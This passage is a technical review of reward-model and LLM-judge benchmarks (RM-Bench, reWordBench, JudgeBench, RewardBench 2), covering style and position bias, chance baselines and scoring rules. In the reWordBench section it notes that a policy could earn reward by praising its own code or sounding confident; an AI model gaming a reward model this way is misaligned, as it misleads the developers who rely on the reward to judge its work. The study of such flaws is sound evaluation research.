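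Training method also affected scores. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with DPO models trained on the same four datasets, and the DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points higher for every dataset. Without the starting model's probabilities in the score, the DPO models did worse than the ordinary reward models.

RM-Bench's overall average adds little to older benchmarks for ranking reward models. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.98 between RM-Bench and the first RewardBench. One group trained all 17, so the agreement may be weaker among more varied models. Liu and colleagues report a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies. RM-Bench is probably most useful for diagnosis, because two models with the same average can have quite different faults.

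### What later work found about style

If formatting causes the gap between easy and hard accuracy, making a reward model less sensitive to formatting should narrow it. *SteerRM* (2026) tests this by finding features inside a reward model that respond to formatting and suppressing them, without retraining. Across six reward models, hard accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points and easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average, as one would expect if some of the correct easy judgments had depended on formatting. But the changes are small compared with a gap like Skywork's 42 points, so either the method misses much of the formatting signal or length and other cues account for the rest.

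*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text as cues alongside length. Tone is another cue. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers in *One Bias After Another*, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Training on such scores would plausibly teach a model to sound confident when it shouldn't.

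Efforts to remove length bias can also go too far. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. They then compared both versions with the same wrong solutions. An older reward model was at chance with the short correct solutions but usually chose correctly when they were padded. Several newer models, trained on datasets curated to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long. This problem would appear as a low easy score on RM-Bench, which is another reason not to look at hard accuracy alone.

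### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

RM-Bench gives the two responses different styles. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, instead made the same kind of change to both responses, or to the prompt, in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. They applied 28 such changes to items from the first RewardBench and tested ten of its leading reward models. These are some results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a later version of the model above:

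| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Prompt and both responses paraphrased | 91% | 75% |
| Shorter names and less spacing in both programs | 93% | 91% |
| Formats of the two final mathematics answers swapped | 95% | 73% |
| "Bad" added to each line of the right program, "good" to the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
| Each program followed by the other, where it never runs | 93% | 15% |

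The swapped formats help explain why scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs were so high. In every pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could score 100% by always preferring the boxed answer. When the formats were swapped, Skywork's model scored 22 points lower, so it had apparently relied on the format to some extent. It still got 73%, so it also used other information. InternLM2-20B-Reward did not score lower after the swap.

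The "good" and "bad" comments are a much less natural test, since few programmers label their working code as bad. They still matter for training, because if a policy earns more reward by praising its own code, training will reinforce the praise. Skywork's accuracy didn't change when both programs carried the comment "bad".

The paraphrases are closer to ordinary variation, and the loss on them is 16 points. Some of that loss could come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since Llama 3 70B wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a few. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that 39 of 40 paraphrases by GPT-4.1 kept their meaning in a similar experiment. If Llama's were anywhere near as good, changes in meaning explain only a small part of the loss.

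The changes also reshuffled the ranking. Of the seven conventional reward models, the most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Small differences at the top of the old leaderboard were therefore weak evidence of which model was better.

Wu and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a reward model to match human scores $s$ while giving a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores, by minimizing

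$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on consistency. On RewardBench's Chat Hard part, the average drop in accuracy from all the changes shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. Accuracy on the altered items rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original items fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, so a developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have picked the less robust model.

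Researchers have since applied the idea beyond text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that score a robot's progress towards a goal. It counts the cases in which rewording the goal changes the score between failing and passing.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

A reward model used to train a policy has to catch the mistakes that the policy makes. If the planted errors differ from those mistakes, a good score on the benchmark might not carry over to training.

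The case for planting errors is largely practical. The builder knows where the error is, can choose its type, and can keep the rest of the response the same. *Tricky²* (2026), a set of programs with bugs inserted by language models, concedes that natural bugs would be more realistic but argues that collecting them at scale isn't feasible. Planting also works well where software can confirm the error. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) includes formal proofs with two assumptions swapped, and faulty proofs with misleading comments that explain each step. A proof checker can reject these proofs without relying on the model that planted the error.

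Planted errors can also be hard to find. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers, and the best models of the time found at most 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. The errors GPT-5 inserted were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, either because GPT-5 wrote subtler ones or because it filtered out more of the easy ones. The difficulty of such a test therefore depends partly on which model inserts the errors.

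In *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks for false statements by language models, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that planted errors may carry traces of how they were made. A detector could learn to spot these traces and still miss natural errors. Human checks may not reveal the difference. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated them as more plausible than the real ones. Yet the model's bugs were tidier and less varied, and 46% were faults in the logic of a condition. RM-Bench's annotators checked that an error was present, which is an even weaker test of realism.

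An experiment on training suggests that models can be much better at recognising planted errors than natural ones, even when the errors themselves match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions with planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. On small Sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of those made by a model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, a Gemma 3 model recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, although the planting program could reproduce 99% of the natural errors exactly. One plausible reason is that a natural error occurs where the preceding steps make it look right to the model, while a randomly planted one can occur anywhere. These were tiny models correcting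 themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models.

Malik and colleagues made the most direct comparison of natural and prompted errors for reward models while building RewardBench 2. They collected factual errors that models had made unprompted, and others that models had made on instruction. Items with only natural errors were the hardest for reward models, but there were too few of them, so the final set combines 213 natural items with 269 prompted ones. Malik and colleagues also report correlations above 0.85 between scores on item sets assembled in different ways, though this seems to concern mainly whether one model or several wrote the responses.

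RM-Bench's results support the same conclusion. Skywork's model scored 80% on the normal comparisons in chat, where the errors are planted, but 66% in mathematics and 57% in code, where they are natural. This is weak evidence by itself because the subjects also differ, but together with Malik and colleagues' finding, it suggests that the normal chat score somewhat overstates how well a reward model would catch a policy's own factual mistakes. The evidence of style bias is stronger, because the easy and hard comparisons use the same errors, and the bias is just as clear in mathematics and code, where the errors are natural.

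## Test formats and what counts as chance: RewardBench 2 and others

A reward model that assigned random numbers would score about 50% on RM-Bench. This is the benchmark's chance baseline, the score of a judge with no information about correctness. On other benchmarks, guessing might score 33%, 25% or 0%, depending on how many responses the judge sees and how the benchmark scores ties and contradictory verdicts. A score of 50% can therefore be chance on one benchmark and fairly good on another.

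### One pair, two orders

With one pair and one verdict, a guesser is right half the time. JudgeBench asks for one verdict in each order, and a pair counts as right with two right verdicts, or with one right verdict and one tie. Suppose a judge picks the correct response with probability $w$ and declares a tie with probability $t$, independently each time. Its expected score is

$$w^2 + 2wt$$

A judge that flips a coin for each verdict has $w = 1/2$ and $t = 0$, so it scores 25%. A judge that picks win, tie or loss with equal probability scores 1/9 + 2/9, or 33%. No other mix of independent guesses does better, because more ties would produce more double ties and fewer ties would produce more contradictions.

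A judge that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 0%. To get 50%, a guesser has to choose one response from each pair at random and keep that choice when the order changes.

| Guesser | One order | JudgeBench's rule | Both verdicts must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin flip per pair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fresh coin flip per verdict | 50% | 25% | 25% |
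| Win, tie or loss, evenly | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Always the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts ties as wrong and assumes the correct response comes first in half of the comparisons. The last column is a stricter version of consistent accuracy, in which a tie never raises the score. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses this version.

Position bias alone can explain some very low scores. A judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability $b$ gets both orders right with probability $b(1-b)$. For Mistral 7B, which picked the first response in 89% of its judgments, this gives an expected score of 9.7%, close to its actual 7.4%.

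### What GPT-4o's 50.9% means

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o judged 178 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs correctly, or 50.9%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is true if the guesser sticks to one choice per pair. A guesser that flipped a coin each time it saw a pair would get about 88 pairs right, far fewer than GPT-4o.

It helps to split the score in two. If a judge never declares ties, then

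$$\text{consistent accuracy} = C \times A$$

where $C$ is the share of pairs on which its two verdicts agree and $A$ is its accuracy on those pairs. Imagine two judges that both score 48%. One is consistent on 96% of pairs and right on half of them, so it is guessing. The other is consistent on only 60% of pairs but right on 80% of those. The second judge clearly knows something about correctness, and the headline score hides it.

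The same quantities give the accuracy the judge would have with a single verdict per pair, averaged over the two orders. A contradictory pair always contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so

$$\text{one-order accuracy} = C \times A + \frac{1-C}{2}$$

For the two imaginary judges, this is 50% and 68%. For GPT-4o, it could be from 50.9% (if it never contradicted itself) to 75.4% (if every pair it failed was a contradiction).

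Tan and colleagues give inconsistency rates for the fine-tuned judges but not for GPT-4o. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) later took one verdict per pair from 21 judges, and GPT-4o scored 66.7% on JudgeBench. If its one-order accuracy was the same in Tan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32% of pairs and was right on about 74% of the others. Its 56.6% score with the longer prompt gives estimates of 20% and 71% instead. All these estimates are rough because the prompts differed.

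So GPT-4o probably wasn't guessing on most pairs, but it was still a poor source of labels. Under the first estimate, a developer who ran 100 such pairs in both orders and discarded the contradictory verdicts would keep 68 labels, about 17 of them wrong.

### Position bias and other contradictions

Xu and colleagues found that judges contradict themselves more as tasks get harder, which they read as a sign of random guessing. Norman and colleagues also found more contradictions on harder tasks. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 13% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

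"Random" is not quite the right word, however, because verdicts can depend consistently on the order of the responses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) ran four small open models as judges on 100 pairs. Repeating a pair in the same order never changed a verdict, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of them. A judge can respond to order consistently without being able to tell which response is correct.

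For the same reason, running a judge several times with the answers in the same order is a poor test of its reliability. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of all the judges (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it also favoured one position in about 69% of its MT-Bench verdicts.

A judge can contradict itself without favouring one position. Two of the fine-tuned judges on JudgeBench, Skywork's 8B and 70B models, never declared a tie or gave an unusable answer, so their totals show which position they picked when they contradicted themselves. The 8B judge contradicted itself on 66 pairs, picking the first response both times on 31 and the second both times on 35, so it had no clear preference for either position. The 70B judge contradicted itself on 64 pairs and picked the first response both times on 52, so position bias explains most of its contradictions.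 The 8B judge's answers on its 66 pairs seem to have been unstable enough that any change in the prompt could change them.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two response orders removes a preference for one position. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,850 pairs and concludes that averaging makes verdicts more robust but not more accurate. This is plausible, because averaging doesn't help a judge that can't tell which response is correct.

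### Reward models in the same table

A reward model that guesses gets 50% on JudgeBench, because it can't pick a different response when the order is swapped. An AI judge that guesses afresh for each order gets 25%. This difference is large enough to change conclusions. Skywork released a judge and a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 53.4% and 62.3% on JudgeBench. The judge picked a different response when the order was swapped on 18.9% of pairs. Counting half of those pairs as correct gives its accuracy in a single order, 62.9%, which is about the same as the reward model's score. The same correction raises Skywork's 70B judge from 57.4% to 66.6%, above the best reward model's 64.3%.

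The two-order rule measures something that matters, because contradictory verdicts leave the user without an answer. But a user who needs an answer for every pair can toss a coin whenever the judge contradicts itself, and get the one-order accuracy on average. One-order accuracy therefore seems fairer for comparing judges with reward models.

Developers can also have an AI judge rate each response separately. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one such judge alongside its pairwise judges and points out that it is consistent by design. But separate ratings often tie, which matters a great deal on RewardBench 2.

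### RewardBench 2: one right response against three

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the scorer has to pick the one right response out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that real people typed into a chatbot, collected by the WildChat project.

New prompts matter because most earlier benchmarks took theirs from tests that developers also use to evaluate finished language models. A reward model's score may then correlate with the finished model's score only because both tests contain the same questions. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used tests and found no overlap.

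| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Reach other answers |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request, fully or in part, where it should | Comply |
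| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | One of several equally good answers | Incorrect answers |

Malik and colleagues checked some domains more thoroughly than others. In mathematics, they had several models answer each question, took the most common answer as a provisional reference, and had a small model grade the responses against it. They then checked every item by hand, because differences in rounding and units cause errors in automatic grading. In safety, they checked half the items by hand and left out categories on which people reasonably disagree. For the focus items, they used the same method as LLMBar's neighbouring instructions, and checked the method but not every item.

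For precise instruction following, small programs check whether a response obeys the constraint. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, because otherwise a judge might have to choose between a poor response that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that breaks it, and it isn't obvious which is better. Malik and colleagues also dropped constraints that ruin any response, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

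### Why chance is 25%, and what happens to 80%

To be right on RewardBench 2, a reward model has to score the right response above each of three wrong ones. A guesser wins each of these comparisons half the time, so one might expect it to win all three with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same score for the right response. If that score beats one wrong response, it is probably a high score and so more likely to beat the others. With random scores, the chance of winning the second comparison after the first is 2/3, and the chance of then winning the third is 3/4:

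$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

A simpler way to see this is that each of the four responses is equally likely to get the highest random score.

Because of the same dependence, a pairwise score can't be converted into a score on four responses. Suppose a reward model prefers the right response to each of three wrong ones 80% of the time. If its errors all fall on the same prompts, the right response loses to all three on 20% of prompts, and the score on four responses is also 80%. If its errors never coincide, each wrong response wins on a different 20% of prompts, and the score falls to 40%. If its errors are independent, the score is 51%. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, it is about 61%.

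If a model's pairwise accuracy is $q$, its accuracy at picking the one correct response out of four lies between $1 - 3(1-q)$ and $q$. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop would happen even if the material were no harder, because there are more wrong responses to beat.

ArmoRM, the top reward model on the first RewardBench, shows how much this varies by domain. Its safety score fell from 92.2% to 82.2%, but the change of format alone could have lowered it to 76.6%, so the new safety items may be no harder than the old ones. The format change could have lowered its 97.3% on the old reasoning part only to 91.9%. It scored 66.1% on the new mathematics items, so those are much harder for it, although the old part also included code. On focus it scored 76.6%, about the same as its 76.8% on the old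 Chat Hard part, even though it had to beat three wrong responses instead of one. The individual focus comparisons are therefore probably easier for it than the old ones.

### Questions with several right answers

The 102 items in the Ties domain have more than one right answer. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, but there is no reason to score red above green.

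The score for this domain is a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown (which is not in the rainbow) 3.0. It passes both tests. If it gives green 3.2 instead, it still passes the first test but fails the second, because red and green are 1.8 apart and green and brown are only 0.2 apart. Training on scores like these would push a policy towards saying "red" every time, even though "green" is equally correct.

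Chance on Ties is much lower than 25%. If an item had four right answers and four wrong ones, random scores would put all the right ones on top once in 70 tries. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so a random scorer that got almost nothing on Ties would get about 21% overall. A model that scores much lower than that systematically prefers wrong answers. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some bad reward models on reversed preferences, and their lowest-scoring reward model got 6.1%.

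### Two ways to ask a judge, and what to do with tied ratings

Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for AI judges. One shows all four responses and asks for the best. The other shows one response at a time and asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated response counts as the judge's choice. They report each judge's better result, which favors the judges because a reward model gets only one attempt.

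Judges often give several responses the same rating. RewardBench 2 gives half a point if the right response shares the top rating with one other, a third if it shares with two, and a quarter if all four tie. This is what breaking ties at random would earn on average. A judge that rates every response 7 out of 10 therefore gets exactly 25%.

Scores can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used the same rating prompt on the five domains other than Ties but counted every tie as wrong. Under this rule, the judge that always answers 7 gets 0%, and a judge that picks ratings from 1 to 10 at random gets about 20%.

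Lail and Markham found that GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% with one rating per response and 81.5% when they averaged eight ratings. Ties fell from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. If every tie in the single-rating test was between two responses, one of them correct, partial credit could have raised that score by up to 10 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from breaking ties rather than from better judgment on prompts where the judge already had a clear favourite.

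### The scores of 2025

These are some of the original RewardBench 2 scores, in per cent. They are more than a year old and are of little use for judging current models.

| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B, reward model | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
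| Claude Opus 4, judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1, judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 67.7 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, judge | 64.9 | 56.8 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

Precise instruction following was by far the hardest domain, and GPT-4o's 33.1% there was not much better than guessing. A program can easily check the constraints in these prompts, so a developer wouldn't need a reward model for them. Still, the low scores suggest that reward models and judges of the time gave little weight to small explicit requirements.

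Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28 points lower in mathematics than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model. The prompt, tied ratings or a problem with reading its answers seem likelier explanations than Pro being so much worse at mathematics, and any of these could also affect other judges in the table.

The formats also make scores look closer or further apart than they are. GPT-4o's 64.9% here and the 66.7% that Norman and colleagues measured on JudgeBench look alike. Norman and colleagues recommend correcting such figures for chance with Cohen's kappa:

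$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect judgment gives 1. GPT-4o has a reported kappa of 0.31 on JudgeBench. Applying the formula to its 64.9% accuracy on RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%, gives 0.53. GPT-4o was therefore much further above chance on RewardBench 2, although its accuracy there was slightly lower.

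### Longer lists: RewardMATH and RMB

Malik and colleagues list three benchmarks that had more than two responses per prompt before RewardBench 2: RewardMATH, RMB and PPE Correctness. RewardMATH covers only mathematics and reuses existing problems. PPE Correctness draws its questions from existing tests with checkable answers. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) cover more than 49 everyday scenarios and test reward models on both pairs and best-of-N lists. They argue that older evaluation methods differ too much from what reward models do in practice.

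If a list has $n$ responses and only one counts as right, chance is $1/n$. Scores on pairs and on lists therefore have different baselines and shouldn't be averaged without a correction. Occasional errors also lower scores more on longer lists. A reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy scores between 70% and 90% on lists of four, and between 10% and 90% on lists of ten.

This makes lists a better test for best-of-N sampling, where one overrated wrong answer is enough to spoil the result. But real samples often include several right answers, and the reward model has to rank only one of them first. A list with a single right answer represents harder prompts, on which the policy rarely succeeds.

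### How much of a difference is luck

Even a judge with a fixed level of skill would get a somewhat different score on a different sample of questions. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. It is 8 points for the 154 knowledge pairs, 10 for the 98 reasoning pairs, 13 for the 56 mathematics pairs and 15 for the 42 coding pairs. GPT-4o's 61.9% on coding is therefore compatible with a true score from 47% to 77%.

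RewardBench 2 is larger, but its overall score gives all six domains equal weight, so one Ties item counts almost five times as much as one Focus item. The small domains add most of the noise. For a model scoring around 76%, the margin of error on the overall score is a little over 2 points, and the top three scorers above differ by no more than that.

These margins are for single scores. A comparison between two judges on the same test can be more precise, because only the items on which they disagree matter. GPT-4o's longer prompt got 20 more JudgeBench pairs right than the plain one. That gap would be unlikely to be luck if the results differed on 60 pairs, split 40 to 20, but could plausibly be luck if they differed on 150, split 85 to 65. Readers can't tell which is the case from the two percentages alone. Lail and Markham deal with this by resampling the same prompts for both methods,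 and other papers could easily do the same.

### One benchmark, several scoring rules

Papers that report a JudgeBench score don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | Pairs | What counts as right | Fresh guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 350 | Right in both orders, or right once and tied once | 25%, or up to 33% with ties |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 350 | Right in both orders | 25% |
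| Norman and colleagues | 350 | One verdict, right | 50% |
| Morandi | 350 | One verdict, right | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues | 620 | Higher rating for the right response, each rated alone | 40% to 50% |

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses both the 350 GPT-4o pairs and the 270 Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs. Its judges rate each response from 1 to 5. Two random ratings on that scale tie a fifth of the time, so the chance baseline is 40% if ties count as wrong and 50% if they earn half a point.

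Llama 3.3 70B's scores show how much the rule matters. On the same 350 pairs, it scored 48.6% in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, which looks like guessing, but 66.4% in Norman and colleagues'. Norman and colleagues also found that the model changed its verdict on 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs when the order changed. Switching from two orders to one should add half of that, about 13 points. The remaining 5 points or so of the gap presumably come from different prompts and settings.

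Comparing scores calculated under different rules can also hide progress or make it appear where there was none. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) reports 64.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt, almost exactly what Tan and colleagues reported for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Morandi took one verdict per pair, while Tan and colleagues took two, one in each order. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had changed its verdict on 17% of pairs, the median in Norman and colleagues' tests, it would have scored about 56% under a two-order rule. Morandi's main result, a rise from 64.6% to 78.6% with a more elaborate prompting method, doesn't have this problem because both figures use the same rule.

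Scoring rules can differ even within one table. Whitehouse and colleagues require both orders to be right for JudgeBench but use a single random order for RewardBench, RM-Bench and pairs from PPE Correctness. A judge that guesses afresh each time would score 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Llama 3.1 8B's 32.3% on JudgeBench is therefore about 7 points above chance, and its 54.7% on PPE Correctness is about 5 points above.

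## Why a strong model can fail to tell right from wrong answers

GPT-4o could solve about half of JudgeBench's problems, yet it did little better than that at choosing between a right and a wrong solution. The rule that counts contradictory verdicts as errors explains part of this, but GPT-4o was still wrong on a third of the pairs when it gave one verdict for each. Tan and colleagues built the benchmark around an explanation, which can be written as an argument:

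1. A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem, or do something about as hard.
2. JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others.
3. GPT-4o will therefore often fail to solve the problem when it judges, and then it can't tell which response is right.

Step 2 holds by design, but only for GPT-4o, and the filter also lets in some questions that GPT-4o usually gets right. Other models will struggle for the same reason only if they find the same questions hard. Step 1 is an empirical claim, which Tan and colleagues tested by asking four of the judges to answer the questions themselves.

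### Solving and judging the same problems

Each cell gives the percentage of problems the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly when prompted to give its own answer first.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
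| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(Tan and colleagues print Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round, but only this order fits the number of questions in each part and the overall score.)

Three of the four models have nearly the same overall score on both tasks, and all four rank in the same order. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge a pair is highly correlated with its ability to solve the problem, that math errors are generally easier to identify, and that code is harder to evaluate.

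Similar percentages don't mean similar skill, however, because guessing earns different amounts on the two tasks. A random answer to a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, and a random program practically never works, but a judge that flips a coin for each verdict gets 25% on JudgeBench. Suppose a judge is right whenever it can solve the problem and flips coins otherwise. If it can solve a share $s$ of the problems, its expected score is

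$$s + \frac{1-s}{4}$$

If GPT-4o had solved the questions it could and guessed on the rest, it would have scored 66% as a judge, which is 9 points more than it got. The other three models also scored 8 to 11 points below what this strategy would have given them.

Position bias might explain the shortfall. A judge that always picks the first response when it is unsure scores nothing on those pairs, so its overall score is exactly $s$, close to what three of the models got. But position bias does no harm on average with only one verdict per pair, so GPT-4o should be right on the 54.6% of pairs it can solve and half of the rest, or 77% in total. Norman and colleagues measured 66.7%. They used a different prompt, so the 10-point gap is only suggestive, but something seems to have drawn GPT-4o towards the wrong response when it couldn't solve the problem.

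The formula also weakens the conclusion about mathematics. It predicts a judging score of 69% from GPT-4o's solving rate of 58.9%, and the actual score of 75% is only about three pairs higher. Guessing could account for much of the apparent advantage of judging over solving. Llama 3.1 405B solved and judged about equally well.

In coding, all four models scored lower at judging programs than at writing them, by 14 to 38 points. Guessing can't explain this gap, because it can only raise a judge's score. There are only 42 coding pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same for every model. A likely reason is that solving a mathematics problem gives the judge a number to compare with the two responses, while solving a programming problem gives it a third program, which doesn't show which of the other two fails on some unusual input. To find that out, the judge has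 to trace both programs without running them.

### Evidence that judges solve the problem

Later studies with more models found the same correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as judges on pairs in which exactly one response was correct. Across the models, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in code. This is weaker evidence for step 1 than it looks, because strong models tend to be better at everything, so the two scores would rise together even if no judge tried to solve the problems.

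The text that models write before giving a verdict is more direct evidence. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions and check one another's answers without reference answers. The questions included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about texts. In the cases Zhou and colleagues read, the verifiers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the response. Verifiers whose own solution was wrong rejected right answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of right answers came with a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

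False rejections were also concentrated on the hardest problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports from the same study that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. So judges often do what step 1 describes, though about 60% of the false rejections on hard problems must have some other cause.

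Solving ability also helps verifiers more on some problems than on others. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers' accuracy rose steadily with their solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly improved.

### Shouldn't checking be easier than solving?

One reply to step 1 is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 323 takes some searching, but confirming that 17 × 19 is 323 takes one multiplication. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it picks out good ones.

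Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured verifier gain for 37 models on nine tasks. Each verifier saw a problem and an answer and had to call the answer correct or incorrect. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 19 percentage points.

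Gains were largest for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics, and smaller for common sense, social science and specialised science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues say this agrees with earlier work by Song and colleagues, who found that models could improve their own Sudoku answers by checking them, but not their answers to factual recall questions. Gains were also small for matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking. A shortcut does exist (multiply both sides by a random vector and compare), but the models probably didn't use it.

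The reply therefore holds for some problems, but JudgeBench contains few of them. Its largest part is exam questions, such as which muscle moves the jaw to the right, and a judge can't check an answer to these by substituting it back into the question. The two responses narrow ten options to two, which helps a little. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 33% of the knowledge questions and judged 49% of the pairs correctly, almost exactly what it would score by judging correctly where it could solve the question and guessing at random on the rest.

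A model may also correct the errors it can detect while solving a problem, so that only errors it can't detect remain in its answer. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

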